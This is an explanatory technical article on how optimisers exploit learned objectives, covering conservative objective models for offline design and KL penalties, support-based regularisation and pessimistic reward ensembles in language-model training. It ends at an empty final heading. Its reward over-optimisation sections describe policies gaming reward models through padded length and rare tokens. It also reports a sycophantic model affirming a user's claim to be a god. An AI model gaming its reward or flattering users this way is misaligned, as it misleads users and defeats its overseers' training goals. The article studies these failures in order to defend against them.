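# Conservative objectives and invariant representations as defences against exploitation of learned objectives

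## How an optimiser exploits a learned objective

Many problems in engineering and machine learning require finding the input that maximises some quantity: the material that superconducts at the highest temperature, the DNA sequence that binds a protein most tightly, or the answer that a user finds most helpful. This quantity is the true objective. Measuring it takes a laboratory experiment or a person's judgement, so engineers often optimise a learned objective instead, which is a model fitted to past measurements that predicts the true objective for unmeasured inputs. Exploitation is optimisation that raises the prediction through the model's errors, without raising the true objective.

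The model usually comes from regression. An engineer starts with a fixed dataset of N designs, each a list of numbers xᵢ with a measured score yᵢ. A neural network, which is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters, computes a prediction f̂(x) for any design. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average squared error small:

(1/N) Σᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

This sum covers only designs in the dataset, so the prediction for any other design is whatever the fitted formula happens to give.

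The search then holds the parameters still and changes the design. The gradient ∇f̂(x) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest from x, and gradient ascent takes repeated small steps in that direction, with η as the step size:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇f̂(xₜ)

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, describe regression followed by gradient ascent as the prevalent method. This method can start from the best known designs and make them much worse. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, ran it for 200 steps from the 128 best designs in each of eight datasets. One task was to shape the body of a simulated four-legged robot so that it runs fast. The best robot in the data scored 0.565 (the scale is explained later in this section), while the best robot that gradient ascent produced scored 0.293. Exploitation is a strong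 tendency but not a certainty, since the same method performed about as well as much more elaborate ones on four of the eight tasks.

### Why the highest prediction is usually too high

Suppose ten designs all have a true score of exactly 50, and a model predicts each score with an independent random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. One such set of predictions is 47, 58, 41, 52, 66, 50, 39, 55, 44 and 48. These average 50, which matches the true score, but an optimiser picks the design with the highest prediction. Here that is the fifth design, which has a predicted score of 66 and a true score of 50.

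The highest prediction overestimates the chosen design's value on average, and the gap grows as the search widens. The highest of ten such predictions averages about 65, the highest of a hundred about 75, and the highest of a thousand about 82, while the chosen design is worth 50 every time.

Real designs differ in quality, so a high prediction normally reflects some merit as well as some error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split for a simple case, in which the prediction equals the true score X plus independent noise Z and both follow a normal distribution. If the noise averages zero, a design with prediction p has an expected true score of

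E[X] + (p − E[X]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If true scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and prediction errors have the same standard deviation, a design predicted to score 70 has a true score of 60 on average, because half of its predicted 20-point lead over the mean is error.

The formula also implies that the expected true score keeps rising as the prediction rises, only more slowly, so noise of this kind limits the gains from optimisation but does not make it harmful. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the true score rise and then fall in their experiments, and concluded that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or some other mechanism was at work. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the learned objective still rises while the true objective falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model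 does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the score on the learned objective really does improve, but the improvement no longer reflects progress towards the goal.

Searching more designs can lower the true score of the one chosen if the model's errors are larger on some designs than on others. Suppose the optimiser can choose from the ten designs above and another ten that are worse, each with a true score of 40. The dataset contains nothing like the worse designs, so the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 30. The highest prediction in the worse group averages about 86, against 65 in the better group. The optimiser now usually picks a design with a true score of 40, whereas it would have picked one with a score of 50 from the original ten.

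Gradient ascent on a real problem resembles this second case. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) note in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that valid designs often fill only a thin region of a high-dimensional space. Most directions lead out of that region, and the search moves toward any overestimate outside it. The robot body above has 60 adjustable numbers, and the controller of a hopping robot, another Design-Bench task, has 5,126.

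### Designs from a fixed dataset, and language models trained on a reward model

Researchers have studied the problem mostly in two settings. One is offline model-based optimisation, where the task is to find a good design using a fixed dataset of scored designs, with no new evaluations. Kumar and Geng (2021), in *Designs from data*, use drug design to explain how this differs from ordinary practice. A conventional procedure repeatedly modifies and tests a drug, while the offline version has only the records of drugs already tested. This matters for exploitation because an overestimate that a test would expose at once goes undetected until the search is over.

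The other setting is the training of language models. A language model, which researchers in this setting call a policy, assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. Engineers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical reward. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make responses with high rewards more probable. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler optimiser that does not change the policy. It draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, almost exactly as in the example of the ten designs.

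| | Offline design | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| What the optimiser changes | the design x | the policy, or the choice among its responses |
| Data | designs with measured scores | pairs of responses with a recorded preference |
| Learned objective | regression model | reward model |
| True objective | the physical property, such as speed or binding strength | what people value in a response |
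| Usual optimiser | gradient ascent on the design | reinforcement learning, or best-of-n sampling |
| Starting point | the best designs in the dataset | a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training |
| Departure | distance from the dataset | divergence from the reference policy |

In the last row, a design's distance from the dataset measures how far it is from the data used to train the learned objective, but a policy's divergence from the reference policy does so only if the responses that people compared came from that reference policy or something close to it. Experimenters often arrange this. When the condition doesn't hold, a policy can stay close to the reference policy and still produce text on which the reward model has had little training.

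### Errors outside the data and errors within it

In both settings, the difference between the inputs a model trained on and those the optimiser produces is called distribution shift, and it causes errors outside the training data. The regression constrained predictions only near the measured designs, so the model's predictions may be far too high where it has no data. Lambert gives the example of a language model policy that repeats rare tokens (fragments of words) because an artefact of reward-model training gives them high scores.

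Errors within the data arise differently, from spurious features, which correlate with the score in the data but do not cause true value. Suppose that people prefer thorough answers, and that in the comparisons thorough answers are mostly the longer ones. A reward model can then fit the comparisons well by rewarding length, but it will also reward the optimiser for long answers that are not thorough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models also extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length when the policy is trained on preferences without a separate reward model.

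Sometimes the preference data itself is flawed. Lambert attributes part of language models' sycophancy, their habit of telling users what they want to hear, to data that gives too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to accuracy. In an extreme case, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o led the model to affirm a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet.

The two kinds of error need different data to correct them. Measurements from the empty region correct an error outside the data. More comparisons of the same sort don't correct an error within the data, and may entrench it, because they contain the same correlation. Correcting it requires data in which the correlation doesn't hold, such as long answers that are bad. In practice, the two kinds of error can occur together. For example, a reward model that learned to favour length within the data will continue to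 favour it for responses longer than any it trained on.

### Two families of defence

Conservatism is any defence that lowers the score of inputs, or penalises policies, for departing from the data. Conservative objective models train the learned objective to give low scores to the designs that gradient ascent would reach. Language-model training usually uses a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Pessimism is a form of conservatism that lowers each prediction in proportion to its estimated uncertainty. All of these defences can also rule out improvements, because a design better than every design in the data usually has to differ from them. Kumar and Geng call this tension one of the core challenges of the offline problem. For example, the function −x² − y² is highest where x and y are both zero. A dataset may contain points with x near zero and points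 with y near zero, but none with both. The best point then lies outside the data, and a search using a model that has learned how the two terms add up can find it only if the defence allows the search to go there.

The other family, invariance, changes the representation, which is the vector of internal features from which the model computes its prediction. "Invariance" has two meanings in this literature. Matching invariance addresses errors outside the training data. It means training the representation so that optimised inputs and training inputs have the same feature distribution, in the hope that a prediction rule fitted on the training inputs will carry over to the optimised ones. Invariant objective models are the main example. Feature invariance addresses errors within the training data. It means training the representation so that the prediction ignores features that do not affect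 true value, so that a reward model would give the same score to an answer and to a padded copy of it. Neither kind implies the other, since a reward model can ignore length and still be wildly wrong about text unlike anything in its data, and a representation with perfectly matched distributions can still encode length.

### How researchers measure success

A defence works if the true objective ends up high, so an experiment needs some access to the true objective after the optimiser has finished. For designs the standard measure is the normalised score from Design-Bench, a benchmark suite that covers materials, robots, controllers and biological sequences. A method proposes 128 designs, an evaluator scores them all, and the best one counts, averaged over eight runs. Trabucco and colleagues normalise its raw score y as

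(y − y_min) / (y_max − y_min)

where the minimum and maximum come from the full dataset, most of whose best designs the method never sees. For the task of binding a protein to a DNA sequence of eight letters, the benchmark hands over only the worse half of all 65,792 possible sequences (32,898 of them), and the best of these scores 0.439. A score of 1 equals the best design in the full dataset, and a score above 1 beats it.

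*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still compares 25 methods by their best-of-128 score, which rewards a method for one good design among 128, whatever the rest are like. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a method has stopped exploitation. On the four-legged robot task, CMA-ES, a classical search method that samples designs around a moving centre, has the highest best-of-128 score in the original comparison (1.214, with a large spread between runs). But the median score of its designs is −0.045, below the worst robot in the full dataset. This may not matter to somebody who can build and test 128 candidates, but the median is more informative for somebody who can build only one. In two of the eight tasks, the evaluator is itself a learned model, trained on more data than the method receives. The superconductor evaluator's ranking of unseen materials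 agrees closely with the measurements (a rank correlation of about 0.92, where 1 is perfect), and the drug-molecule evaluator's ranking agrees less closely (0.71).

Language-model experiments replace the human judge in a similar way. Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward, a stronger evaluator that stands in for the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and these labels served to train and validate smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The experimenters then optimised against the small models and plotted the gold reward against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy π from the reference policy π_ref:

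KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over responses y drawn from π of [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

This is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely give. For best-of-n sampling it follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand. With d as the square root of the divergence, and gold reward counted from zero at the reference policy, the best-of-n curve fits

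R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Gold reward peaks at d = α/2β. By d = α/β it is back to zero, so all the optimisation has gained nothing. Gao and colleagues chose this formula on data up to a thousand samples and then confirmed its predictions up to sixty thousand. They also warn against comparing different optimisers at equal divergence, because reinforcement learning uses up far more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same effect.

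The position of the peak depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Under their law, the achievable gain in gold reward is roughly the square root of the permitted divergence K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. K should therefore grow only with log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles K and raises the achievable gain by about 40 per cent. The theory behind the law assumes that the quality of each response is random and independent, much like that of the designs in the numerical example, so it does not account for a spurious feature that many responses share.

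Gold reward cannot reveal an error within the data if the gold model shares that error. For example, if the gold model also favours long answers, a policy that pads its answers will look successful on the plot.

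## The case for conservatism: objective models that score unfamiliar designs low

The simplest remedy for exploitation is to keep the search close to the data. CbAS and model inversion networks (MINs), two methods for offline design, do this with a generative model, a network that learns what the designs in a dataset look like and proposes similar ones. Kumar and Geng object that an improved design usually lies at the edge of the data, so the generative model has to be accurate where it has few examples. On the hopping-robot controller, the best design from CbAS scored 0.141, while the best one in the dataset scored 1.0.

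In 2021 Trabucco and colleagues proposed correcting the learned objective instead. Their conservative objective models (COMs) run the search repeatedly during training and lower the predictions for the designs it reaches. The final search is ordinary gradient ascent on the corrected model. The method needs only one network, with the same architecture for every task, and no separate model of what a valid design looks like. It also targets the errors that matter, since a learned objective can be wrong about most of the design space without harm if it doesn't overestimate the designs the search visits. Trabucco and colleagues contrast this with making the model smoother, a common defence against inputs altered to fool a classifier. Smoothness may not help when a small change to a design sharply changes its true score.

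### Origins in offline reinforcement learning

COMs adapt a method from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns how to act from a log of past actions and rewards, without trying any actions itself. The learned objective is a Q-function, Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Its training target for each logged step is the reward received plus its own prediction for the action that the policy being learned would take next. If the log doesn't contain that action, the prediction may be far too high, and training copies the error into the predictions for earlier steps.

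Conservative Q-learning adds two terms to the training loss. One lowers Q for the actions that the new policy favours, and the other raises it for the actions in the log. The first term alone prevents overestimates, but it makes the predictions much too low. On one log from a hopping robot, Kumar and colleagues found that the predicted value was too low by 157 with the first term alone and by 7 with both. The policy trained with both terms also earned more reward, 1,866 against 1,028 with the first term alone. The lowest prediction from 20 separately trained networks, a standard cautious estimate, was too high by 885,000.

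The method helped most on logs that mixed good and bad behaviour. On a walking-robot log that combined random and expert actions, its normalised score was 91.1, while the best of five other methods scored 2.7. On logs from a single policy, its lead was small or absent. These gains may not carry over to design. A design model has no chain of training targets through which an overestimate can spread, so an overestimate does harm only if the search finds it.

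### How COMs train the learned objective

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a design x₀ from the dataset and run 50 steps of gradient ascent from it on the current model, to reach an endpoint x₅₀.
2. Lower the prediction for x₅₀.
3. Raise the prediction for x₀.
4. Move the prediction for x₀ towards its measured score.

A single loss covers the last three steps:

α · (E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)]) + ½ · E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²]

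Here E_μ is the average over the endpoints and E_D is the average over the dataset. Minimizing the first term lowers predictions at the endpoints, and minimizing the second raises them on the dataset. The third term is ordinary regression, and α sets the weight of the first two relative to it. The second term is included because a network's predictions for similar designs move together, so the first term alone would also lower predictions for designs in the dataset.

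The endpoints move as the model changes, so training keeps correcting newly overrated designs. After training, the search starts from the best designs in the dataset and takes 50 steps, the same number as in training, so it stays within the region where training has lowered the predictions.

A small example shows what the loss does to predictions. Suppose that there are two kinds of design, A and B, which all have a true score of 50. Kind A makes up 75 per cent of the dataset but only 25 per cent of the endpoints, and kind B the reverse. If the model could set its prediction for each kind separately, and the endpoints stayed fixed, the loss would be smallest at

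f̂ = y − α(μ/D − 1)

where μ and D are the kind's shares of the endpoints and of the dataset. With α = 10, the prediction is 56.7 for A and 30 for B. The average over the dataset is still 50, but the average over the endpoints has fallen to 36.7. The model now strongly favours the familiar kind, although both are equally good.

The penalty lowers correct predictions as well as mistaken ones, because nobody has measured the endpoints. In a real network, similarity to the data protects a good endpoint. Regression helps keep predictions up for measured designs, and so for designs that resemble them, but not for endpoints far from the data.

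### The threshold τ

A suitable α depends on the scale of the scores, which differs from task to task. Trabucco and colleagues therefore rescale the scores in each dataset to a standard deviation of 1 and fix the size of the gap instead:

minimise ½ · E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] subject to E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)] ≤ τ

Training raises α while the gap exceeds τ and otherwise lowers α towards zero. Because every ascent starts from a design in the dataset, the gap is the average rise in the prediction over 50 steps. For continuous designs τ is 0.5, which lets the model predict an average improvement of half a standard deviation. For DNA and protein sequences τ is 2.0.

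In this formula, a higher τ weakens the conservatism, and an unlimited τ would leave plain regression. Yet Trabucco and colleagues report that a higher τ made the search more stable on the two tasks where they varied it. This is odd, since they also report that searching with COMs is more stable than searching with a plain regression model.

Conservative Q-learning, which uses the same kind of threshold, suggests an explanation. Kumar and colleagues tried thresholds of 2, 5 and 10. At 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and predicted values fell to around minus a million. At 10, on logs of human demonstrations, the penalty often failed to prevent overestimates, and predicted values rose above a million. A threshold that is too low can therefore destabilise training, and raising it would then help. If the same happened with COMs, the remark holds only for the range tested, and stability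 must get worse again at some higher τ. Alternatively, the curves may be mislabelled. In either case the remark is a poor guide to setting τ, which an engineer has to do without seeing the true objective.

### What the lower bound covers

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the model does not overrate the endpoints on average:

E[f̂(x_T)] ≤ E[f(x_T)]

where f is the true objective and x_T is the endpoint of T steps of ascent from a random design in the dataset. The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a theory of very wide networks in which a formula gives the effect of each training step on every prediction. The kernel G(x, x′) measures how far an adjustment at x′ moves the prediction at x. With λ as the size of a training step, one step of conservative training changes the prediction at x, compared with regression alone, by

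−λα · (E_μ[G(x, x′)] − E_D[G(x, x′)])

The averages are over x′. The prediction at x falls if x resembles the endpoints more than it resembles the data, and rises if it resembles the data more. The proof shows that the average prediction over the endpoints never rises, so a large enough α brings it below the average true score.

The proof also assumes that the learned and true functions are both Lipschitz, meaning that each has a maximum rate at which it can change as the design changes. The learned function's maximum rate must be well above the true function's. Otherwise the prediction might not be able to fall fast enough away from the data to get below the true score.

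The first limitation of this result is that it concerns only an average. In the example above, the average prediction over the endpoints was 13.3 too low, but the prediction for kind A was 6.7 too high. An engineer who builds the design with the highest prediction would choose kind A. Trabucco and colleagues write in their introduction that COMs never overestimate unfamiliar designs close to the data, which is a stronger claim than the one they prove.

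The bound also applies only to the region that ascent reaches from the data in T steps. For the final design, the bound needs an extra allowance that depends on the design's distance from the other endpoints. In the experiments, the threshold τ determines α, so nothing ensures that α is as large as the proof requires.

Even if a model's predictions were a lower bound on the true value of every design, the chosen design would not necessarily be good. A model that predicted minus a million for every design outside the dataset would meet this condition but be useless for finding improvements.

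### Results on Design-Bench in 2021

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven Design-Bench tasks, with eight runs of each. COMs had an average best-of-128 score of 0.985. The next best method, which averaged 0.852, also used gradient ascent, but on the mean prediction of several separately trained networks (an ensemble). Plain gradient ascent on one network averaged 0.750. These figures are dated, since Design-Bench has grown to eight tasks and researchers have proposed many more methods.

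COMs' lead over the ensemble came entirely from the four tasks with continuous designs. About half of it came from the hopping-robot controller, where COMs scored roughly 1.3 times the ensemble's 1.586. Scores on this task can go far above 1, so it weighs heavily in the average. Its scores also vary widely between runs (the ensemble's standard deviation was 0.454). Trabucco and colleagues also report that COMs and MINs each came within one standard deviation of the best score on four of the seven tasks.

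Unpenalised ascent did better than COMs on two tasks. On superconducting materials, plain ascent scored highest, at 0.518. On TF Bind 8, which involves binding a protein to a short DNA sequence, the ensemble scored 0.986, plain ascent 0.977 and COMs 0.945. The DNA result is more reliable because its scores are measurements rather than a learned evaluator's predictions.

The methods also took different numbers of steps, 50 for COMs and 200 for plain ascent, whose scores came from Design-Bench. The extra steps could have lowered plain ascent's scores, because it can reach good designs and then make them worse if it continues too long. A second experiment avoids this problem by recording the true score after every step for both methods. Plain ascent's scores soon declined, while COMs reached good designs and stayed there. This is better evidence for conservatism than the average score, since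 someone with only offline data can't tell when to stop.

The median design was much worse than the best of 128. COMs' median scores averaged 0.590 over the seven tasks, still the highest of any method tested, with MINs next at 0.574. The table gives the medians for six tasks. It omits the seventh, a fluorescent protein, on which the gradient methods scored nearly the same.

| Task | Best design in the dataset | Plain ascent, median | Ensemble ascent, median | COMs, median |
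|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.469 | 0.386 |
| Body of the four-legged Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.519 |
| Body of the four-legged D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.748 | 0.885 |
| Hopping-robot controller | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.243 | 0.375 |
| DNA binding (TF Bind 8) | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.616 | 0.497 |
| DNA for gene expression (UTR) | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.601 | 0.608 |

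On the three robot tasks, plain ascent badly damaged the typical (median) design, and COMs prevented much of the damage. On the superconductor and TF Bind 8 tasks, plain ascent produced typical designs better than anything in the dataset. With COMs, the typical superconductor was slightly worse than the dataset's best, and the typical DNA sequence beat the dataset's best by only about a third as much as it did with plain ascent. The dataset's best design is a demanding standard for a median, and a fairer one would be the median of the 128 starting designs, which would show whether COMs improved the typical design or only harmed it less.

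For the hopping robot, the gap between 0.375 and a best score of about 2 means an engineer still has to test many candidates. COMs came close to their best result after 55 tests, while plain ascent needed about twice as many to reach its own, lower best.

Kumar and Geng also point to later work in which a method based on COMs designed better accelerator chips than several methods that could query a simulator during the search. They add that, in principle, a method with access to new evaluations should always be able to do better than one without.

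### Over-conservatism

A model is over-conservative if its penalty makes it undervalue good unfamiliar designs so much that the search misses them. With a very large α, COMs predict high scores for the designs in the dataset and low scores for everything else. Each measured design then sits on a small peak, and gradient ascent cannot improve on it. The first two terms of the loss don't limit how low a prediction can fall. By contrast, the invariant objective models in *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2022) draw predictions for distant designs towards the dataset's average.

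Conservative Q-learning shows how the cost depends on the data. In the simplest case, with a single decision and no sampling error, it undervalues a policy π by

α · Σₐ π(a) · (π(a)/π_D(a) − 1)

where π_D(a) is the share of action a in the log. The sum is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. For a policy that always takes one action, which makes up a share p of the log, it equals 1/p − 1. If the best action is half of the log, the policy's value comes out too low by α. At a tenth of the log the shortfall is 9α, and at a hundredth it is 99α.

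This penalty depends on how rare the action is in the log, not on how accurately its value can be estimated from the log. An action with ten examples among a thousand incurs the same penalty as one with a million among a hundred million, although a million examples would leave almost no doubt about the action's value. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant in which the undervaluation shrinks as the number of examples grows, which brings the method closer to pessimism.

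*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports results that fit this arithmetic. On two simulated robots, conservative Q-learning performed worse as the proportion of random actions in the log rose. Part of the decline may simply be because the log then had fewer expert actions to learn from.

The same difficulty arises in design, where the best designs are usually a small part of the dataset and better ones are absent from it. But a search that stays near the data is not always over-conservative. Kumar and Geng note that if all the points in their example, where the objective is −x² − y², had lain along a thin line parallel to the x-axis, no offline method could have improved on the data. Such data contain almost no information about the effect of changing y, so a model that discourages the search from changing y loses only improvements that the search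 could have found by chance.

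## The case for conservatism in language-model training: divergence penalties and pessimistic rewards

Conservative objective models correct the learned objective itself. The most common form of conservatism in language-model training instead leaves the reward model unchanged and penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

### The KL-penalised optimum

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward model's score for response y. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

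E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of divergence (it is unrelated to the β in the best-of-n curve above). The best possible policy has a simple form. Writing out the divergence turns the objective into

−β · E_π[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The values π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Dividing each by their sum Z gives a policy:

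π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled.

The coefficient β sets how much extra reward a response needs to make up for being rare under the reference policy. Suppose the reward model gives 0 to every response to a prompt except one garbled response, which it mistakenly gives 2, and which the reference policy produces once in a million times. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces the garbled response about seven times in a million. With β = 0.2 it does so 2 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.1, 99.8 per cent. The optimal policy produces the garbled response more than half the time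 once its lead in reward exceeds β · log(1/π_ref(y)), which is 13.8β here. No finite reward can make the optimal policy produce a response that the reference policy never produces.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out how much the optimal policy gains. The learned reward rises by exactly β times the sum of the two divergences, KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*). If v(y) is the true value of a response, the true gain is

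Cov_ref(v(y), exp(r(y)/β) / Z)

This is the covariance, under the reference policy, between a response's true value and the factor by which training multiplies its probability. When β is large, the factor rises almost linearly with the reward, so the true gain is positive if reward and true value are positively correlated over ordinary responses. When β is small, the factor is very large for the few highest-scoring responses and close to zero for the rest, so the gain depends on the true value of those few. A reward model can therefore be accurate on nearly all of the reference policy's responses and still make the policy worse. If the garbled response has a true value of −5 and the others 0, the true gain is about −0.1 at β = 0.2 and −5 at β = 0.1.

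The over-optimisation curves that Gao and colleagues published in 2022 show the same pattern in practice. When they strengthened the KL penalty, the gold reward levelled off sooner but was no higher at any given divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Actual training also falls short of π*. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward at each divergence for a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n sampling came close to this estimate, but PPO and GRPO, the two reinforcement-learning algorithms they tested, achieved much less reward at the same divergence.

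### Distance from the reference policy as a stand-in

The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and that region depends on the reward model's training data. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore derive the penalised objective with a divergence from π_D, the policy that generated the data. They make explicit that practitioners substitute the reference policy for π_D, which nobody can compute because the responses may come from several language models and from people.

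Staying close to the reference policy offers no protection if the reward model was trained on responses from other sources. Responses far from the reference policy may also be well covered by the training data, for example when the comparisons include answers from a stronger model. The penalty also applies to changes that carry no risk. If a policy always gives one response that the reference policy gave once in a thousand times, its divergence is log 1000, or 6.9, even if people have compared that response with others hundreds of times.

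Zhai and colleagues also object to how the penalty treats single samples. During training, the penalty on a sampled response y is β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). If training has already halved the probability of a poor response, the penalty is −0.69β, which is a bonus. If the reward model also overrates that response, nothing in the objective opposes the mistake. But the bonus disappears once the response regains its original probability, so this effect alone cannot cause a large drift.

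### Modelling the region that the data supports

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, directly model the data used to train the reward model. Their method, BSPO, trains one network both to score responses and to predict the next token in the responses used for reward training. The next-token predictions give an estimate of π_D. A token is "supported" if its estimated probability, given the text before it, exceeds 0.0001, and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

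The penalty acts through the value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. When the latest token is unsupported, BSPO sets the value model's training target to a fixed low number (−15 in the experiments), and it leaves all other targets unchanged. Dai and colleagues prove that, for a policy that uses only supported tokens, the values of those tokens are the same as in ordinary training. In the idealised case, training then converges to the best policy that the data supports. Conservative Q-learning, by contrast, lowers the values of rarer actions more, even among actions that appear in the log.

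To check that the reward model is more accurate on supported responses, Dai and colleagues collected the responses that a policy produced during training and paired each one with the initial model's response to the same prompt. In three runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 76, 72 and 75 per cent of pairs with supported responses, and on 58, 62 and 59 per cent of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on. The measure is useful, but the reward model was still wrong on about a quarter of the supported comparisons, and BSPO does not correct those errors.

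The main experiment used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion, and a policy with 7 billion. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three reward models, while most of the other methods over-optimised. Dai and colleagues also compared BSPO with KL penalties of several strengths, and the penalised policies over-optimised at smaller divergences than those at which BSPO was still improving. This supports the view that the region close to the reference policy differs in shape from the region where the reward model is reliable. The published BSPO algorithm keeps a KL term alongside the new one, so the comparison does not show that the KL penalty can be dropped.

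A further test replaced the gold model with GPT-4o as a simulated human judge. Between training steps 79 and 158, the win rate against the initial model fell from 51 to 47 per cent for PPO and rose from 58 to 62 per cent for BSPO. This test did not include a separate KL-penalised run.

### Pessimism over uncertain rewards

Another approach estimates how uncertain each reward is. Engineers train several reward models, which differ only in their random starting point or in small add-ons to a shared network, and look at how far their scores disagree. There are three common ways to combine the scores into one reward:

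- the mean
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
- the variance penalty, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution p, such as an equal chance of each ensemble score. They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward low, but who pays for the change:

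r̃ = min over Q of (E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p))

This is the policy's own problem with the sign of the reward reversed, and the same algebra solves it. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p · exp(−r/β), and the resulting reward is

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

If three reward models score an answer 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3, the lowest score is 1, and the variance is 2 (dividing by three).

| β | r̃ | Mean − variance/(2β) |
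|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | −1.00 |

As β grows, the adversary is penalised more for changing p, so r̃ approaches the mean. As β shrinks, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the worst case. Expanding r̃ in powers of 1/β gives the mean, then −variance/(2β), then terms for asymmetry and heavier tails. Dropping the later terms leaves the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), which is exact if p is normal. When β is small, this approximation can be too low. In the last row of the table, it gives −1, although no weighting of 4, 4 and 1 can average less than 1.

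The choice of rule can change which answer ranks highest. If all three models score a rival answer at 2.5, the first answer ranks higher under the mean and under r̃ at β = 10, but the rival ranks higher under r̃ at β = 1.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance form for small ensembles because the later terms are hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71 per cent with five models. They also use the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty, so λ needs no separate setting. They acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles and need not be equal, so λ = 1/(2β) is a convenient default that experiments would have to justify.

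The mathematics alone does not justify pessimism either. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain responses. At β = 1, the answer above would score 3.62. The lower figure is preferable because an optimiser selects for overestimates, as in the example of the ten designs.

All of these rules depend on the ensemble's disagreement reflecting its real errors, but an error that every member shares produces no disagreement. Zhai and colleagues found that random starting points alone left their add-on models too similar, so they had to train the models to differ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models brings the trained policy's reward towards the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, but this requires the models' errors to cancel out.

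Pessimism can also make the trained policy worse. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a method that judges each policy by its reward under the worst plausible errors. Its gold reward peaked at 0.79, below PPO at 1.20 and GRPO at 1.27, neither of which allows for such errors. Their own method peaked at 1.43. It instead minimises regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same errors.

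Suppose two responses have predicted rewards of 3 and 2, and the errors in the two predictions could total up to 2 points. In the worst case for reward, the response the policy gives more often is worth 2 points less than predicted. The policy with the highest worst-case reward therefore gives each response half the time, ignoring the prediction that one is better. In the worst case for regret, one response is 2 points better than predicted, and the policy loses reward whenever it gives the other. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the first response 75 per cent of the time, so it still favours the response with the higher predicted reward.

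### Caution in best-of-n selection

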